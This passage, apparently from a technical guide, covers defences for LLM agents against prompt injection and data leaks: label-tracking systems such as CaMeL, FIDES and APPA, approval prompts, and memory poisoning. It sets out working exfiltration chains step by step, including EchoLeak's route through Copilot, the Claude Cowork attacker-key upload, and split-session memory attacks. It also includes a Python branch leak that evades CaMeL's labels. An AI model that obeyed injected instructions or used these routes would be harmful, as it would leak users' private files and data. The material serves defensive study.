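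*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, measures how many AgentDojo tasks each agent can finish without human approval. The researchers chose this measure because real products often ask a person to approve consequential actions, whereas benchmarks let the undefended agent act without asking. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential call finished 24.3% of the tasks. Tracking one label for the whole context raised this to 35.5%, FIDES reached 50.1%, and the researchers' new agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. Unlike FIDES, Prudentia gives the planning model the labels and policies, and requires it to justify reading a variable before it reads it.

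The newest results for CaMeL come from *SecureClaw* (2026), which ran an adapted version on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks three times each, with its policy checks off and on.

| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
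|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Writing the program first stopped nearly every attack on its own. Adding the checks stopped the rest, but also prevented almost half of the work that was completed without them. The completion rates are uncertain by about 20 to 27 percentage points either way because there were only 16 different tasks.

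The attack figures probably make the checks look less useful than they are. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a call that the task's program would never contain. A real attacker would concentrate on the other 47. Their own agent, Randori, completed 31 to 36 of the 48 runs with its checks on, depending on the model. Part of the difference is that Randori's planning model can approve the use of specific untrusted values when it writes the program.

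### Leaks through branches

Both systems follow data that the agent copies or transforms. They are weaker when data affects the outcome by deciding which step comes next. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL, based on an example that is decades old. In Python it looks like this:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("outsider", "rich")
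```

CaMeL would block the email if it depended directly on `balance`, which is private. Here the email depends on `rich`, and CaMeL changes a variable's label only when the program assigns to that variable.

| Step | Balance above the threshold | Balance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First `if` | `tmp` becomes false and private | Skipped, so `tmp` stays true and public |
| Second `if` | Skipped, so `rich` stays true and public | `rich` becomes false but stays public |
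| Third `if` | Email goes out | No email |

In both cases `rich` reveals whether the balance is above the threshold, yet its label is public. This is a small example of Schneider's limit, because in the first column the monitor would need information about an assignment that the run skipped.

CaMeL's privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone, so a web page can't simply insert these lines, and the leak is mainly a gap in the guarantee. A second gap is in the code that retries a failed program, which runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal one more bit of it. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text silently made it trusted. Their language, LLMbda, has a computer-checked proof that rules out label-tracking flaws like these, though an observer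 may still learn something from whether a run finishes.

FIDES deliberately allows untrusted data some influence through branches. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check the latest emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planning model queries the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer, inspects it, and continues only if it is yes. The answer is untrusted, but one bit can't hold an injected instruction, so a developer can write a policy that lets such answers influence consequential calls.

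An attacker who writes one of the emails can still choose the answer and so decide whether the event appears in the calendar. That is harmless for a calendar, but less so if a yes makes the assistant approve a payment. The one-bit limit applies to each answer separately, so an agent that asks a hundred yes-or-no questions about a page lets in up to a hundred bits. Costa and colleagues left this option out of their AgentDojo test, so the zeros from that test don't apply to it.

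### Tasks whose next step depends on the page

Sometimes an assistant can't plan a task without reading untrusted text. If the user asks it to complete the items on a to-do list, it has to read the list to know which tools to call. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by whether the planning model has to see tool results. It does in 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 42.9% of the Slack tasks and 43.8% of the banking tasks.

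CaMeL's program can choose between branches that the privileged model wrote in advance, but a page it reads can't add new steps. In FIDES, the planning model can inspect the page and continue, but its context then becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks most consequential calls, as a session flag would. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to follow instructions in a file, and Costa and colleagues consider these failures intended.

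A capable model may get around CaMeL's restriction. When asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model in two of Garby and colleagues' runs wrote a program with a branch for every tool and used the file's contents to choose among them. The file could then direct the agent much as an injection would. The policy checks were off in these runs, so a developer who relies on CaMeL's design without the checks is exposed to the same risk.

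When the user asks the agent to do what a document says, the program has nothing trusted to compare the document with. Randori failed in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Both failures were on a task in which the user asked it to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same kind, and its developers consider such cases outside what it is meant to prevent. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) makes the same point about the request "follow the instructions on screen", which gives the agent no trusted basis for accepting any value it reads.

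For the office assistant, the developer can sort common requests by whether someone could write down the steps before opening any outside content. Summarising a page, forwarding an attachment and sending a report to a named person all pass this test, and hidden variables would avoid most of the blocks that a session flag causes for them. A request to deal with whatever is in the inbox doesn't pass. If most requests are like that, FIDES or CaMeL would add a lot of complexity for little gain over two flags.

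Neither system protects the quality of an answer. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reviews scientific papers and reads one claiming that leading experts consider it the best work in its field. The agent may write too favourable a review without making any forbidden calls. Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as provably protecting the choice of calls and the flow of data, but not the agent's judgement. The leaks that Garby and colleagues found suggest that the rating for data flow is too generous.

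### Estimating which inputs the model used

Instead of hiding untrusted text, a program can let the model read everything and then estimate which inputs affected each output. If the supplier's page had no effect on the lunch email, the email doesn't need the page's label. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes one such tool, NeuroTaint, which traces the influence of untrusted data through recorded runs.

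*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its estimate on attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text when producing the next word. Xu, Li and colleagues proved that, to a first approximation, an input can affect the output only through attention. They also proved that weak attention doesn't rule out an effect, and attention can be strong even for text the model doesn't use. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate real use. The developer chooses what share of real influences Sightline may miss, and Sightline sets its threshold to match.

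Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on recorded AgentDojo runs of an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, while the best of seven other methods removed 38.3%. It missed 3.9% of real influences, within the permitted 5%. A FIDES-style rule applied to the remaining labels blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per model call. For a closed commercial model, it can use the attention of an open model that reads the same text.

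This brings back the kind of uncertainty that labels were supposed to remove. Even if 8% of attack calls could get through, a test of 34 attack calls would have more than a 5% chance of recording no misses. The permitted miss rate is also an average, and it holds only if the calls in use resemble those Sightline was calibrated on. An attacker can look for text that influences the model without producing the usual attention pattern, and the recorded attacks weren't designed to do that. Sightline is therefore better suited to choosing which blocks a person should review than to lifting blocks automatically. *APPA* (2026) keeps the cautious labels and instead changes how the monitor handles the agent's run.

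## Letting a blocked send go through

Suppose a supplier emails to ask whether Tuesday's meeting is still on, and the user tells the office assistant to reply. The both-flags rule blocks the reply because reading the inbox has already set both flags. Labels on individual values help only partly, because the right reply depends on the supplier's email. Anyone who wants an agent to answer email therefore has to let some blocked calls through.

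Doing so is declassification, a deliberate and authorised loosening of a label or a block. A developer has four main ways to do it.

| Way to permit the call | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves it | An attentive person and a complete prompt | The person approves out of habit or sees too little |
| The destination is on an approved list | Nobody else receiving data sent there | The destination forwards the data, or the attacker has an account there |
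| A program cleans the data first | The program recognising everything it should remove | The attacker uses a form it doesn't recognise |
| An isolated branch reads the untrusted content and returns a value from a fixed set | Every permitted value being safe to act on | The value is permitted but false |

### Asking a person

Meta's Rule of Two calls for human approval when a task needs all three of the rule's properties in one session. But an ordinary approval prompt looks the same for the email in log B as for the one in log A. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) explains, the information someone needs to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself, so the program has to add it to the prompt.

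For an email, the prompt should show the recipient's exact address, the full content, the user's request and the untrusted sources the session has already read. In log B, the user would see that the assistant read the supplier's page, that the request was only for a summary, and that the contract terms are about to leave the company. The program has to write this prompt itself, because a hijacked model could describe the email misleadingly. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing security labels and the origin of the data, since an attacker can't alter the labels. The program must then send exactly what the person approved.

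"Full content" includes the parts of a message that people don't normally see. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes the Copilot Cowork leak, in which the agent could message its own user without approval. The image addresses in a Teams message included download links that gave anyone access to the user's files. Cowork's record of the action never showed the message's content, even when the user clicked on it. The attack worked in all five trials.

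OpenAI applies a similar check to web addresses. If a request would pass information from the conversation to a third party, ChatGPT either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

A complete prompt doesn't help if nobody reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports roughly 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

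Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 instead of 937.

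The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default. Even so, the drop over a session is a good reason to ask rarely.

Users who see too many prompts may also turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` is approving whatever code that script contains.

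People reject more requests when they have something meaningful to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. A session rule can reduce the number of requests by asking only about calls it would otherwise block. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed with o3-mini. An agent that asked before every consequential call needed 48.2 on average, one with a single label for its context needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. The researchers assumed that people would approve legitimate calls and stop malicious ones, so these numbers measure only how often the agent asks.

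Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, can instead ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted text. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But any hidden instruction the user overlooks also becomes trusted, and the later calls go ahead without asking the user. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer an equivalent for private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on who receives it and why.

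A model can also give the approval, as in auto mode, but it can make mistakes too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

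### Approved destinations and EchoLeak

A list of approved destinations lets some sends through without asking the user. For instance, the developer might exempt email to colleagues from the session rule, because an attacker can't normally read their mailboxes. Approving web domains is much riskier, as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed in 2025.

Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, documents and chats. Aim Labs, a security research group, found the flaw in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes an attack that got past one protection after another:

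1. The attacker emails an employee. The instructions in the email appear to address the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier doesn't flag them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains the most sensitive information in the context. Copilot normally removes external links, but its filter misses the less common notation used here.
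4. The chat window tries to load the image automatically. The browser accepts images only from approved domains, and the attacker's domain isn't one of them.
5. The image address therefore points to a Microsoft Teams service on an approved domain. That service fetches whatever address it receives, so it contacts the attacker's server and passes on the data.

The employee doesn't have to click anything. Aim Labs had already found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before it became public, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*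 (2026).

Retrieving the email and the internal material sets both flags, so the both-flags rule would have stopped this attack if the inventory had marked image loading as outbound. An exemption for Microsoft's own domains would still have let the data out.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the same weakness a year later in Copilot's enterprise search, where the approved domain was Bing. Bing's image search fetches any picture address it receives, so it could also contact the attacker's server. This version required the victim to click a link to a genuine Microsoft site, which opened Copilot with the attacker's instructions already entered as a search.

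In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, a trusted service forwarded the data to someone else. In the January 2026 attack on Claude Cowork, the data stayed with the approved service, Anthropic's API, but the agent used the attacker's key, so the files went to the attacker's account. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrates the attack with instructions hidden in a document that the user uploaded to help analyse a folder of confidential property files. Cowork didn't ask anyone to approve the transfer, and the attacker received a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers.

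The network filter had checked the domain but not the account. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts requests to the Anthropic API only if they carry the token issued to that Cowork session. The proxy runs on the user's side, inside Cowork's virtual machine, because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. Anthropic now treats each entry on a list of allowed domains as a "capability grant", meaning that it permits everything someone can do at that domain.

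An allowed domain can also change owners. Willison describes a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, which allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data on their server. Google's Antigravity had a more basic problem, because its default allowlist included a site where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it.

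One alternative is to approve exact web addresses instead of domains. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT automatically opens an address only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found it. The crawler is unlikely to have found an address that the model has just composed from private data. But an agent can still reveal information by which known addresses it opens. If the crawler had indexed a site like Ayush Paul's, where each link stood for a letter, an agent might be able to spell out a name.

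For the office assistant, the developer should list individual mailboxes and, for web services, the permitted account as well as the domain. The list should leave out services that fetch from or forward to other addresses. The send in Log B would still go through if the supplier's mailbox were listed.

### Cleaning the data

A program can clean untrusted text by removing instructions, or clean private data by removing whatever the recipient shouldn't see. Under the both-flags rule, either kind of cleaning would be enough to allow the send if it worked perfectly. Removing instructions requires detecting injections, and EchoLeak's first step evaded detection by using ordinary business language. Removing private data is more promising when the private parts are in known places, such as the salary column of a spreadsheet.

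It also matters when the program cleans the data. If it removes the salary column before the model reads the spreadsheet, the model can't leak the salaries. If it cleans only the outgoing email, the model has already read the salaries and can encode them in a form the program doesn't recognise, as GPT-4o did with ROT13.

In SearchLeak, Copilot cleaned its answers too late. It converted potentially dangerous formatting to harmless text only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived and requested an image in it before the conversion. Varonis found that the image was harmless text in the finished answer, but the request had already sent the data.

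A redaction program needs testing on the kind of data it will handle, because a name that is harmless in one document may reveal a whistleblower in another. Removing private data leaves any hidden instructions in place, so the program can leave P false for the cleaned version but still has to set U if an outsider could have written the text.

### Reading in an isolated branch

The program can have a temporary copy of the agent read the supplier's email instead of cleaning it. *APPA* calls this copy a child branch. Before the branch opens anything, the main session fixes the form of its answer, for example "yes" or "no" to whether the supplier is asking about Tuesday's meeting. The branch reads the email and returns one of those values, and the program discards the rest of the branch's conversation. The main session can then send a standard confirmation to the supplier's address in the company's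 contact list.

The supplier's text never reaches the main session, so the session's flags don't change. *APPA* allows the branch to return yes-or-no values, numbers within set limits and choices from a fixed list, but not free text, which could contain another injection. This resembles FIDES's hidden variables and quarantined model, except that the branch can call tools. The branch suits confirmations and sorting, but a reply that must address the details of a complaint needs one of the other exceptions.

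A branch has to start with the label of the session that created it. Otherwise, an agent that had already read the contract terms could open a branch and send the terms from there as if they were public. The session rule also has to apply inside the branch, because discarding a branch doesn't undo actions such as sending an email.

The most important limit is that a permitted value can be false. As with the yes-or-no answers in FIDES, a hostile email might cause the branch to answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no", which matters much more for a payment than for a meeting confirmation. *APPA* therefore treats the answer as untrusted unless the deployer has explicitly chosen to trust it.

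The deployer can make that decision by asking what would happen if the agent sent the worst permitted value. In *APPA*'s tests of email sorting, the agent could mark messages only as "normal" or "spam". A hostile email could make the agent choose the wrong label, but it couldn't make the agent mark it as important.

A fixed set of answers can also leak small amounts of private data. A yes-or-no answer about a confidential file carries one bit, and a number between 1 and 1,000 carries about ten. If the main session will send the answer outside the company, the deployer also has to decide whether the recipient may have that information.

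### APPA's approval for one exact call

*APPA*, which first appeared in July 2026, combines all of these exceptions in one system, apart from the simple list of destinations. Each session has a label with a trust level and the set of people who may see the session's data. Like the both-flags code, the monitor judges a call by the label the session would have after the call, but it also checks the actual result before the model sees it. When the monitor blocks a call, it tells the agent which exceptions the deployer's policy makes available.

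Suppose a support agent has to read a customer ticket that only staff may see and also file a public bug report. Reading the ticket in the main session would restrict the session's label to staff and block the report. The agent can avoid this by reading the ticket in a branch or by having an approved program clean it. If it reads the ticket directly, it can no longer file public reports from that session, but it can still ask for permission to send one particular email.

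That permission comes from an authority, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The deployer sets limits in advance on what each authority may approve. The monitor shows the authority the complete call and, if the authority approves, runs exactly that call in the same step. The approval can't cover a different recipient or a second email, and it doesn't change the session's label. A hijacked agent can't reuse the approval, but the agent may still persuade a careless approver to accept one harmful call.

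*APPA* also proves that an agent can't remove a block on release by reading more. Suppose that *R* is the set of people who may see everything in the session. If the agent reads a document that only the people in *D* may see, the new set is

*R* ∩ *D*,

the people who are in both sets. This can remove people from *R* but never add anyone. If the supplier isn't in *R*, no sequence of further documents can put the supplier there. The same reasoning works for trust, which can only fall.

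In the earlier example, only Ana and Ben may read anything that draws on both the contract terms and the profit margins. An agent that has read both could find a memo stating that the supplier may see the margins. Reading the memo doesn't unblock the email, whether the memo is genuine or planted by an attacker. To unblock it, someone with the authority has to approve the call, or a deployer-approved program has to change the data's label.

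The proof covers blocks based on who may receive data or how trusted the session is. Some other blocks clear when the agent takes another step. In one test task, the agent must log a legal clearance before it emails contract terms, and the block clears once it has done so. The proof also assumes that the labels are accurate and that the code outside the model works correctly.

### How APPA performed in tests

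*APPA*'s evaluation covered 6,600 episodes, using GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The full protections were on in 1,320 of these, and the rest were comparisons. Half the episodes used a system prompt that encouraged the agent to take shortcuts and follow instructions embedded in content.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Protected episodes | Completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
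| AgentThreatBench | 24 | 720 | 64.2–76.7% | 0 |
| Bench-Corp | 20 | 600 | 87–91% | 0 |

The attacks succeeded more often against less protected agents, in 30.0% to 39.5% of Bench-Corp episodes under permissive policies and 40.0% to 69.2% of AgentThreatBench episodes with the hostile system prompt. These agents also completed more tasks than *APPA*. The difference was small on Bench-Corp, where agents under permissive policies completed 90.0% to 92.5% of tasks. It was large on AgentThreatBench, where ordinary agents completed 83% to 98%, although some of it came from a scorer that required exact phrases.

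The corresponding author works for Archestra, which sells software for AI agents, and the researchers designed Bench-Corp around the mechanisms they were testing. The 1,320 protected episodes come from only 44 tasks, each repeated 30 times, so the absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence than the total suggests. The researchers leave approval fatigue to future work.

A smaller test directly measured whether the right messages got through. *APPA* withheld all 30 deliveries to unauthorised recipients and completed 24 of 30 to authorised ones. In the other six, the agent used the wrong tool for its reply or reworded a required acknowledgement. Two configurations based on FIDES stopped every unauthorised delivery, but they also blocked every authorised one, because their policies didn't record who was allowed to receive each item.

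*APPA* also tests its system with parts removed to see how much the exceptions matter. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88.0% of Bench-Corp tasks, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without the plans for resolving a block. No attack succeeded against any of the three versions.

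## Memory, files and helper agents that outlast a session

An attacker can get past the both-flags rule by splitting log B into two sessions, because the notes and files a session saves remain after its flags are gone.

### A theft split across two sessions

Suppose the office assistant gains a `save_note` tool, and the program loads all saved notes into the context at the start of every session. On Monday, the user asks for a summary of the supplier's page. Hidden text on the page gets the assistant to save a note with an instruction to send the supplier the contract terms whenever they come up. On Thursday, the user asks about a clause in the terms. The assistant reads the terms, follows the note and emails them to the supplier.

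| Step | Flags set if notes have no labels | Verdict | Flags set if notes have labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: `fetch_page` (supplier's page) | U | Allow | U | Allow |
| Monday: `save_note` | U | Allow | U | Allow |
| Thursday: the program loads the note | None | | U | |
| Thursday: `read_file` (contract terms) | P | Allow | U, P | Allow |
| Thursday: `send_email` (terms, to the supplier) | P | Allow | U, P | Block |

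Without labels, Thursday's session looks exactly like log A. The repair is to save the flags with the note and restore them when a session reads it:

```
# when a session saves an item (a note, file or memory entry)
item.U = item.U or U
item.P = item.P or P

# when any session reads the item
U = U or item.U
P = P or item.P
```

A new item starts with both labels false. Adding text to an existing item can make its labels stricter but never looser. The program has to save P as well as U, because a note summarising the contract terms is as private as the terms.

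An item's own label also has to override its folder's label. The developer earlier marked a folder as trusted because only staff could write to it. If the assistant saves a summary of the supplier's page there, the folder contains an outsider's text and its label is wrong.

With this repair, if every note loads at the start of a session, a single note from a web page sets U in every later session. The user can then never again email anything private without an exception. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, therefore labels each memory entry separately. If the program loads only entries relevant to the request, U can stay false until it loads an entry whose label sets U.

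### Trojan Hippo Bench

In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) measured how often split attacks succeed and the drawbacks of stopping them. Their test agent is a simulated email assistant that can read and search an inbox and send, reply to and forward messages. The attacker sends it one email with hidden instructions, which enter its long-term memory when it reads the email. The instructions do nothing until the user mentions money, health, tax, a legal matter or identity documents, then make the assistant email the user's message to the attacker.

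A model is more likely to follow instructions saved in memory than instructions in an email it has just read with a tool, because the program places memories in the system prompt, which models are trained to trust more than tool output.

Das and colleagues used an automated search to write the attack emails. For each combination of topic, memory and defence, a model proposed eight variants at a time, and a program ran the assistant on each one. A second model scored the results from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. The search stopped at a perfect score or after 40 rounds. The researchers then tried the best email on four new cases, three times each, so each success rate comes from 60 runs across five topics. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker received all the personal details in the user's message.

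The table shows how often the attack worked without defences, after 100 harmless sessions had passed between the email and the sensitive message.

| Kind of memory | What the program loads | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | Every fact the model has saved with a memory tool | 85% | 15% |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | The ten most relevant facts that a second model has drawn from past conversations | 80% | 85% |
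| Retrieval | The eight most relevant 512-character pieces of past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Sliding window | As much recent conversation as fits | 100% | 60% |

The highest rates were 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% for GPT-5-mini. Waiting longer didn't steadily weaken the attack, but individual rates are uncertain. When Das and colleagues shuffled the harmless sessions and repeated the test 20 times, the standard deviation was 43 percentage points for retrieval and 33 for the sliding window. When they tried the emails written for GPT-5-mini on the larger GPT-5 without adapting them, the emails still worked 70% of the time with retrieval and 35% with the sliding window, but at most 5% with the other two kinds of memory.

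### What the defences cost

Das and colleagues tested four defences. The first stores only what the user types, and the second stores nothing once a session has read email. The third cuts each memory to 80 characters, so that an instruction is less likely to be stored in full. The fourth, a two-label rule, amounts to the U rule with labels on memories. It blocks all sending once a session has read the inbox or a labelled memory.

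To measure the cost, they scored the assistant on seven types of harmless task. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with retrieval memory:

| Defence | Attack success | Mean task score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99 | 99 |
| Store only the user's messages | 5% | 89 | 70 |
| Store nothing after reading email | 5% | 71 | 0 |
| Cut memories to 80 characters | 30% | 89 | 88 |
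| Two-label rule | 0% | 71 | 0 |

The two-label rule reduced attack success to 0% with every kind of memory and both models. But it also made it impossible to reply after reading mail, and the two averages reflect this loss differently.

The ordinary mean lets good scores make up for bad ones. Two of the seven task types fell to zero, while the other five stayed near 100, and 500 / 7 is about 71. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals,

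*H* = *n* / (1/*x*₁ + … + 1/*x*ₙ),

so one very low score pulls it down sharply. Six scores of 100 and one of 10 have an ordinary mean of 87 but a harmonic mean of 44. As any score approaches zero, so does the harmonic mean. A harmonic mean of 0 therefore says that at least one type of task has become impossible, but not how many.

The two types of task that failed were replying with wording the user had supplied and replying with facts saved while reading email. A third type also involves reading the inbox and replying, so the rule should have blocked it too. But if three types had scored zero, the mean could have been at most 57, and the reported mean is higher. Either the assistant could complete some of those tasks without a blocked call, or the published description is incomplete.

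Having the assistant store nothing after reading email produced the same two averages but broke different tasks. The assistant could still reply to messages, but it couldn't later recall anything from a session in which it had read the inbox. A company whose staff mostly answer email would prefer this defence because it disrupts fewer of their tasks, though it doesn't stop an injection that acts in the same session. Neither average reflects how often people need each type of task, so Das and colleagues recommend weighting the scores by actual use.

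The both-flags rule would block the same replies, since reading the inbox sets both flags.

### The proof and its assumptions

The 0% result also has a proof, which rests on four rules:

1. Reading the inbox or a labelled memory marks the session.
2. The mark stays until the session ends.
3. Everything a marked session saves gets a label.
4. A marked session can't send anything.

The attack fails because the second session can't send an email after reading the saved instructions. The first session saved them after reading the inbox, so rules 1 to 3 gave them a label. The second session must read them in order to follow them, which marks it under rule 1, and rule 4 stops a marked session from sending email. Longer chains fail for the same reason, because a session that reads a labelled memory also labels whatever it saves.

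Like the both-flags guarantee, this one holds for any model and any wording of the attack, but depends on complete tool labels. It also assumes that the program labels every save and never loses a label. Das and colleagues exclude cases where outside text enters an unlabelled memory, and they exclude hidden channels in the arguments of permitted calls.

### Summaries that hide their source

Outside text can easily get into an unlabelled memory if the model that writes the memories also decides where they came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that recommends resuming a certain workflow when setting up a monitor. The model that summarises the session records this as the user's own habit. The summary leaves out the suspicious wording, and a later session treats the advice as if the user had given it.

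In one test, six small open models were asked for helpful memories but not told to track sources. On cases based on AgentDojo, at least 95.8% of the memories presented outside text as the user's history or as something with similar authority, even where few of the attacks later succeeded.

Filtering the memories was unreliable. With one model, a content filter reduced attack success from 93% to 20% on one set of cases, but it also blocked half the legitimate actions. On a set with more indirect wording, attack success stayed at 93%.

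Xu and colleagues instead have the program record the source of each piece of text when it arrives. A claim in a summary gets the authority of its least trusted source, regardless of the summary's wording. The agent can use a memory based on a web page to look something up, but not to justify a payment or an email unless the program has recorded the user's confirmation. No unauthorised high-risk action got through in their tests, where the program had correct source labels and risk ratings.

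Digital signatures don't solve this problem. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that when an agent writes a summary, its signature is valid even if the content came from an attacker, because the agent did write it. The paper also notes that FIDES doesn't carry its labels over into memories that the agent writes.

Their system estimates how strongly each old memory influenced a new one, and passes on the untrusted label only if the influence exceeds a threshold. This preserves more useful memories than labelling everything, but the label can be lost over a long chain of rewrites. In one of their simulations, the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite. By the fifth link it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would label the first summary but not the fifth. Copying the session's flags to everything the session saves avoids this problem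 because it requires no estimate.

### Files that load automatically

Many agents load certain files at startup, such as a description of their role or a list of scheduled tasks. A future session will therefore read anything written to such a file, perhaps when no user is present. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) studied how attacks spread through these files and from one agent to another. They trace the danger to a sequence in which an agent saves untrusted text, an agent later reads it, and that agent then takes a high-risk action.

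Their defence breaks the sequence at a different point for each kind of file:

- The agent can't change files that define its role or policies. Only an administrator can update them.
- The agent can write to ordinary files, but it can't read a labelled one while it still has high-risk tools.
- New memories go into a separate store that doesn't load automatically. The program promotes an entry only if it fits a fixed format and meets limits on its source, scope, authority and lifetime.

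Ordinary programs can still process labelled files if they return only limited output, such as an error code. For example, a syntax checker can test a file without showing its text to the model. The label must be attached to the file itself, not its path, or the agent could remove the label by renaming the file.

Zha and Wang tested the defence on one agent framework, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They haven't yet published figures for the delay it adds, and they say that fixed formats may make memories less expressive.

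### NeuroTaint: tracing influence after the event

If labels are missing or somebody suspects a leak, an auditor can try to reconstruct where the data went. NeuroTaint, the tool in *Ghost in the Agent*, does this from the agent's logs. It looks for three kinds of influence:

- Untrusted text reaches a later call, even if the model has paraphrased it.
- Untrusted text changes which call the agent makes, without appearing in that call.
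- Either of these happens through memory, after the original session has ended.

NeuroTaint saves source labels with each memory and restores them when a later session retrieves it. For every sensitive call, it first compares the arguments with the untrusted text, looking for exact markers, shared wording and similar meaning. If it finds no match, it replaces the untrusted text with neutral text and has a model predict whether the agent would still have made the call. A prediction that it would not have suggests that the untrusted text influenced the decision, though the prediction could be wrong.

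The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted data influences a sensitive call in half of the scenarios. They compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES that flags known paths from untrusted sources to sensitive tools.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real influences found | 187 of 200 | 108 of 200 |
| Influences on a decision, with no copied text | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
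| Influences across sessions or agents | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| False alarms | 16 of 200 | 106 of 200 |
| F1 score (combines missed cases and false alarms; 1 is perfect) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

The comparison favours NeuroTaint because the benchmark tests whether data actually influenced a call, whereas FIDES is designed to block calls that untrusted data might have influenced. Many of FIDES's "false alarms" are cautious blocks that a session rule would also make. The cross-session result is more informative because it shows what happens when labels disappear at the end of a run.

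NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the agent's output merely resembled the untrusted source in subject. It could raise many false alarms for an office assistant that handles many documents about one supplier.

The audit takes an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of work, but it runs after the agent has acted, so it can't stop an email from being sent. It is better suited to finding missing labels and tracing a bad memory to its source, so that someone can delete the memory before another session reads it.

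### When a helper agent isolates untrusted text

An agent can also delegate work to a helper agent with its own context window. As with an isolated branch, the protection depends on what the helper can return.

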